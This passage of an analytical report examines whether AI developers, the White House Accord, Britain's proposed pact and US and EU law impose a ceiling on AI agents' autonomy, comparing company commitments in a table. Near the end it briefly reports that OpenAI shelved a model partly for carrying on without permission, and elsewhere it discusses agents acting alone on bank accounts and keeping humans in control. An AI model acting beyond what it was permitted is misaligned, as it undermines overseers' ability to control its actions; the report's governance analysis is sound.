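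His latest statements are mostly about alignment and regulation. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) reports that he told Axios, "if we can't align it we should not build it". That would not stop Microsoft from building a system it believed was aligned. Business Today's *‘Stop AI development if…’* reports that he also thinks developers should not build conscious AI, and would call for everyone to stop if consciousness began to emerge in training. That wouldn't limit autonomy, since an agent without consciousness could still take actions such as emptying a bank account.

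Microsoft's aim is official, but the company can revise it alone, and Suleyman names no outside body to check it. He told Fortune in September that coordination between laboratories would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are, as Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI chief*. Such disclosures would help outsiders check a limit on capability more than a ceiling on autonomy. Suleyman also admits that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely, so Microsoft can expect commercial pressure to loosen any restriction it adopts alone.

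### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and chairs it, has backed restraint twice in posts on X. In September he wrote that the direction of Amodei's plan was correct, though the details needed working through (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On 30 November, VandeHei and Allen report, he endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact under which humans must always control AI. No other leader of the six has backed such a plain principle about autonomy. But Hassabis didn't say what Google would do differently, and he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". Google's own framework still requires a safety case, rather than a ceiling on autonomy, for some uses of its models.

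Meta has come closest to rejecting a ceiling, because Zuckerberg makes an exception for AI that improves itself. The strongest limit he proposes is that people should direct "the significant majority" of intelligence. If that majority were 80 per cent and the total computing power running AI grew tenfold, the remaining fifth would be twice as large as everything running today. He also wants self-improving systems to be closely monitored, which would be a safeguard on AI that already acts for itself.

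Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, is more pessimistic. He finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, according to the Brazilian column *Dario Amodei defende moderar IA, mas sua turma quer “dominar o mundo”* in Veja. A company could treat this prediction as a reason to stop short or as a reason to give up on control.

Musk's best-known statement of restraint came when he quoted Amodei's September essay on X and added "Dario is right". Berkowitz points out that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, so the endorsement was a change. But he endorsed a slower pace, not a ceiling on autonomy, and xAI's Macrohard project aims to build a software company run by agents.

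Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, signed the White House Accord, but its leader, Jensen Huang, disagreed with Amodei's September call, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

| Developer | Strongest statement | What it bounds | Commitment or view | Can the company change it alone? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control | Capability, and the conditions for building | Commitment | Yes | No; no agreed test of "control" |
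| Anthropic | Full recursive self-improvement is "dangerous and ill-advised" | Independence, at the extreme | View, with a 14-day wait as a trial | Yes | Partly; METR could check the wait |
| Google DeepMind | Humans must always control AI | Independence, undefined | View | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | No "unbounded entity with total autonomy" | Independence, at the extreme | Stated aim of its AI division | Yes | No |
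| Meta | People should direct most intelligence | The share of AI that people direct | View, in an official essay | Yes | No; no measure given |
| xAI | "Dario is right" | Speed | View | Yes | No |

### The White House Accord

Five of the six companies and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Microsoft isn't among the signatories NDTV Profit named. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

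None of these measures limits what an agent may do alone. An auditor of this kind mostly checks whether a company keeps its commitments. Anthropic's rules let agents work under the supervision of software, so an auditor who found 30,000 agents working that way would have no violation to report. If a company adopted a ceiling, the auditor could check whether it was followed, which would make the promise worth more. VandeHei and Allen, writing eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, found no new laws and no real enforcement.

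### The pact that Britain wants

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails:

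- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail requires much less than approval, although the principle sounds like an autonomy ceiling. The firm with a level 5 invoice agent already meets it with a log and an off-switch, even though the firm will usually step in after the money has left. Burnham also spoke of human control "at every level" of AI development, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). This could mean that a person has to approve each stage of building a model, which would be a true ceiling on automated research, or that somebody is responsible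 at each stage.

Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Its advice suggests that the ability to step in may not be enough. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence that they will work on more powerful systems.

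The pact doesn't exist yet, and it would need the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, to join. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

### Whether any law caps autonomy

The American proposals for new law would not set a ceiling on autonomy. Amodei's outline would slow the use of new models and set conditions on them. Senator Sanders wants to limit both pace and capability by forcing a pause and banning the most advanced AI. Neither proposal would stop a firm from letting an ordinary model pay suppliers without supervision.

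David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, also calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture and argues that its rules wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. But Amodei would exempt smaller companies, and OpenAI also argued in 2023 that projects below a significant capability threshold should be exempt from licences and audits. Such an exemption makes sense when the danger comes from capability, but it would suit an autonomy ceiling poorly, because a small model with access to a bank account can pay the wrong supplier as easily as a large one.

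European law comes nearer to a ceiling, though each rule covers a narrow kind of decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank that lets software alone refuse a loan needs an exception, such as the customer's explicit consent, and the customer can then ask for human intervention. The right belongs to individuals, so it would rarely help a supplier that is a company.

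The EU's AI Act sets a stricter limit. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric system, such as face recognition in a crowd, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. This is a full autonomy ceiling because even a more accurate system would still need both confirmations. For other high-risk systems, the Act requires that people can oversee and interrupt the AI, which again is closer to an off-switch than to requiring human approval.

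### Candidates outside the six

Hugging Face researchers wrote the call for a ban on fully autonomous agents, but the argument was their own, and publishing it didn't make it a rule for the company's products. Hugging Face distributes smolagents, a free software library for building agents that act by writing and running code. The person who builds an agent with it decides whether to keep the agent in a sandbox.

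Among withheld products, GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to a case of a ceiling on autonomy, since OpenAI shelved it partly for carrying on without permission. However, OpenAI was enforcing a reliability standard, not a limit on independence. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, but Parekh explains that it is waiting for better software to detect misuse, which concerns what customers do with a model.

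Smaller firms are harder to judge. HubSpot's Breeze asks for approval by default, but customers can turn that off. A bookkeeping company could easily sell software that always waits for a signature and have no reason to announce this as a limit on AI. None of the cases here shows a small developer with a ceiling, but there are too few to show that none exists. Microsoft's invoice agent remains the clearest example of a rule that keeps human approval in a product.
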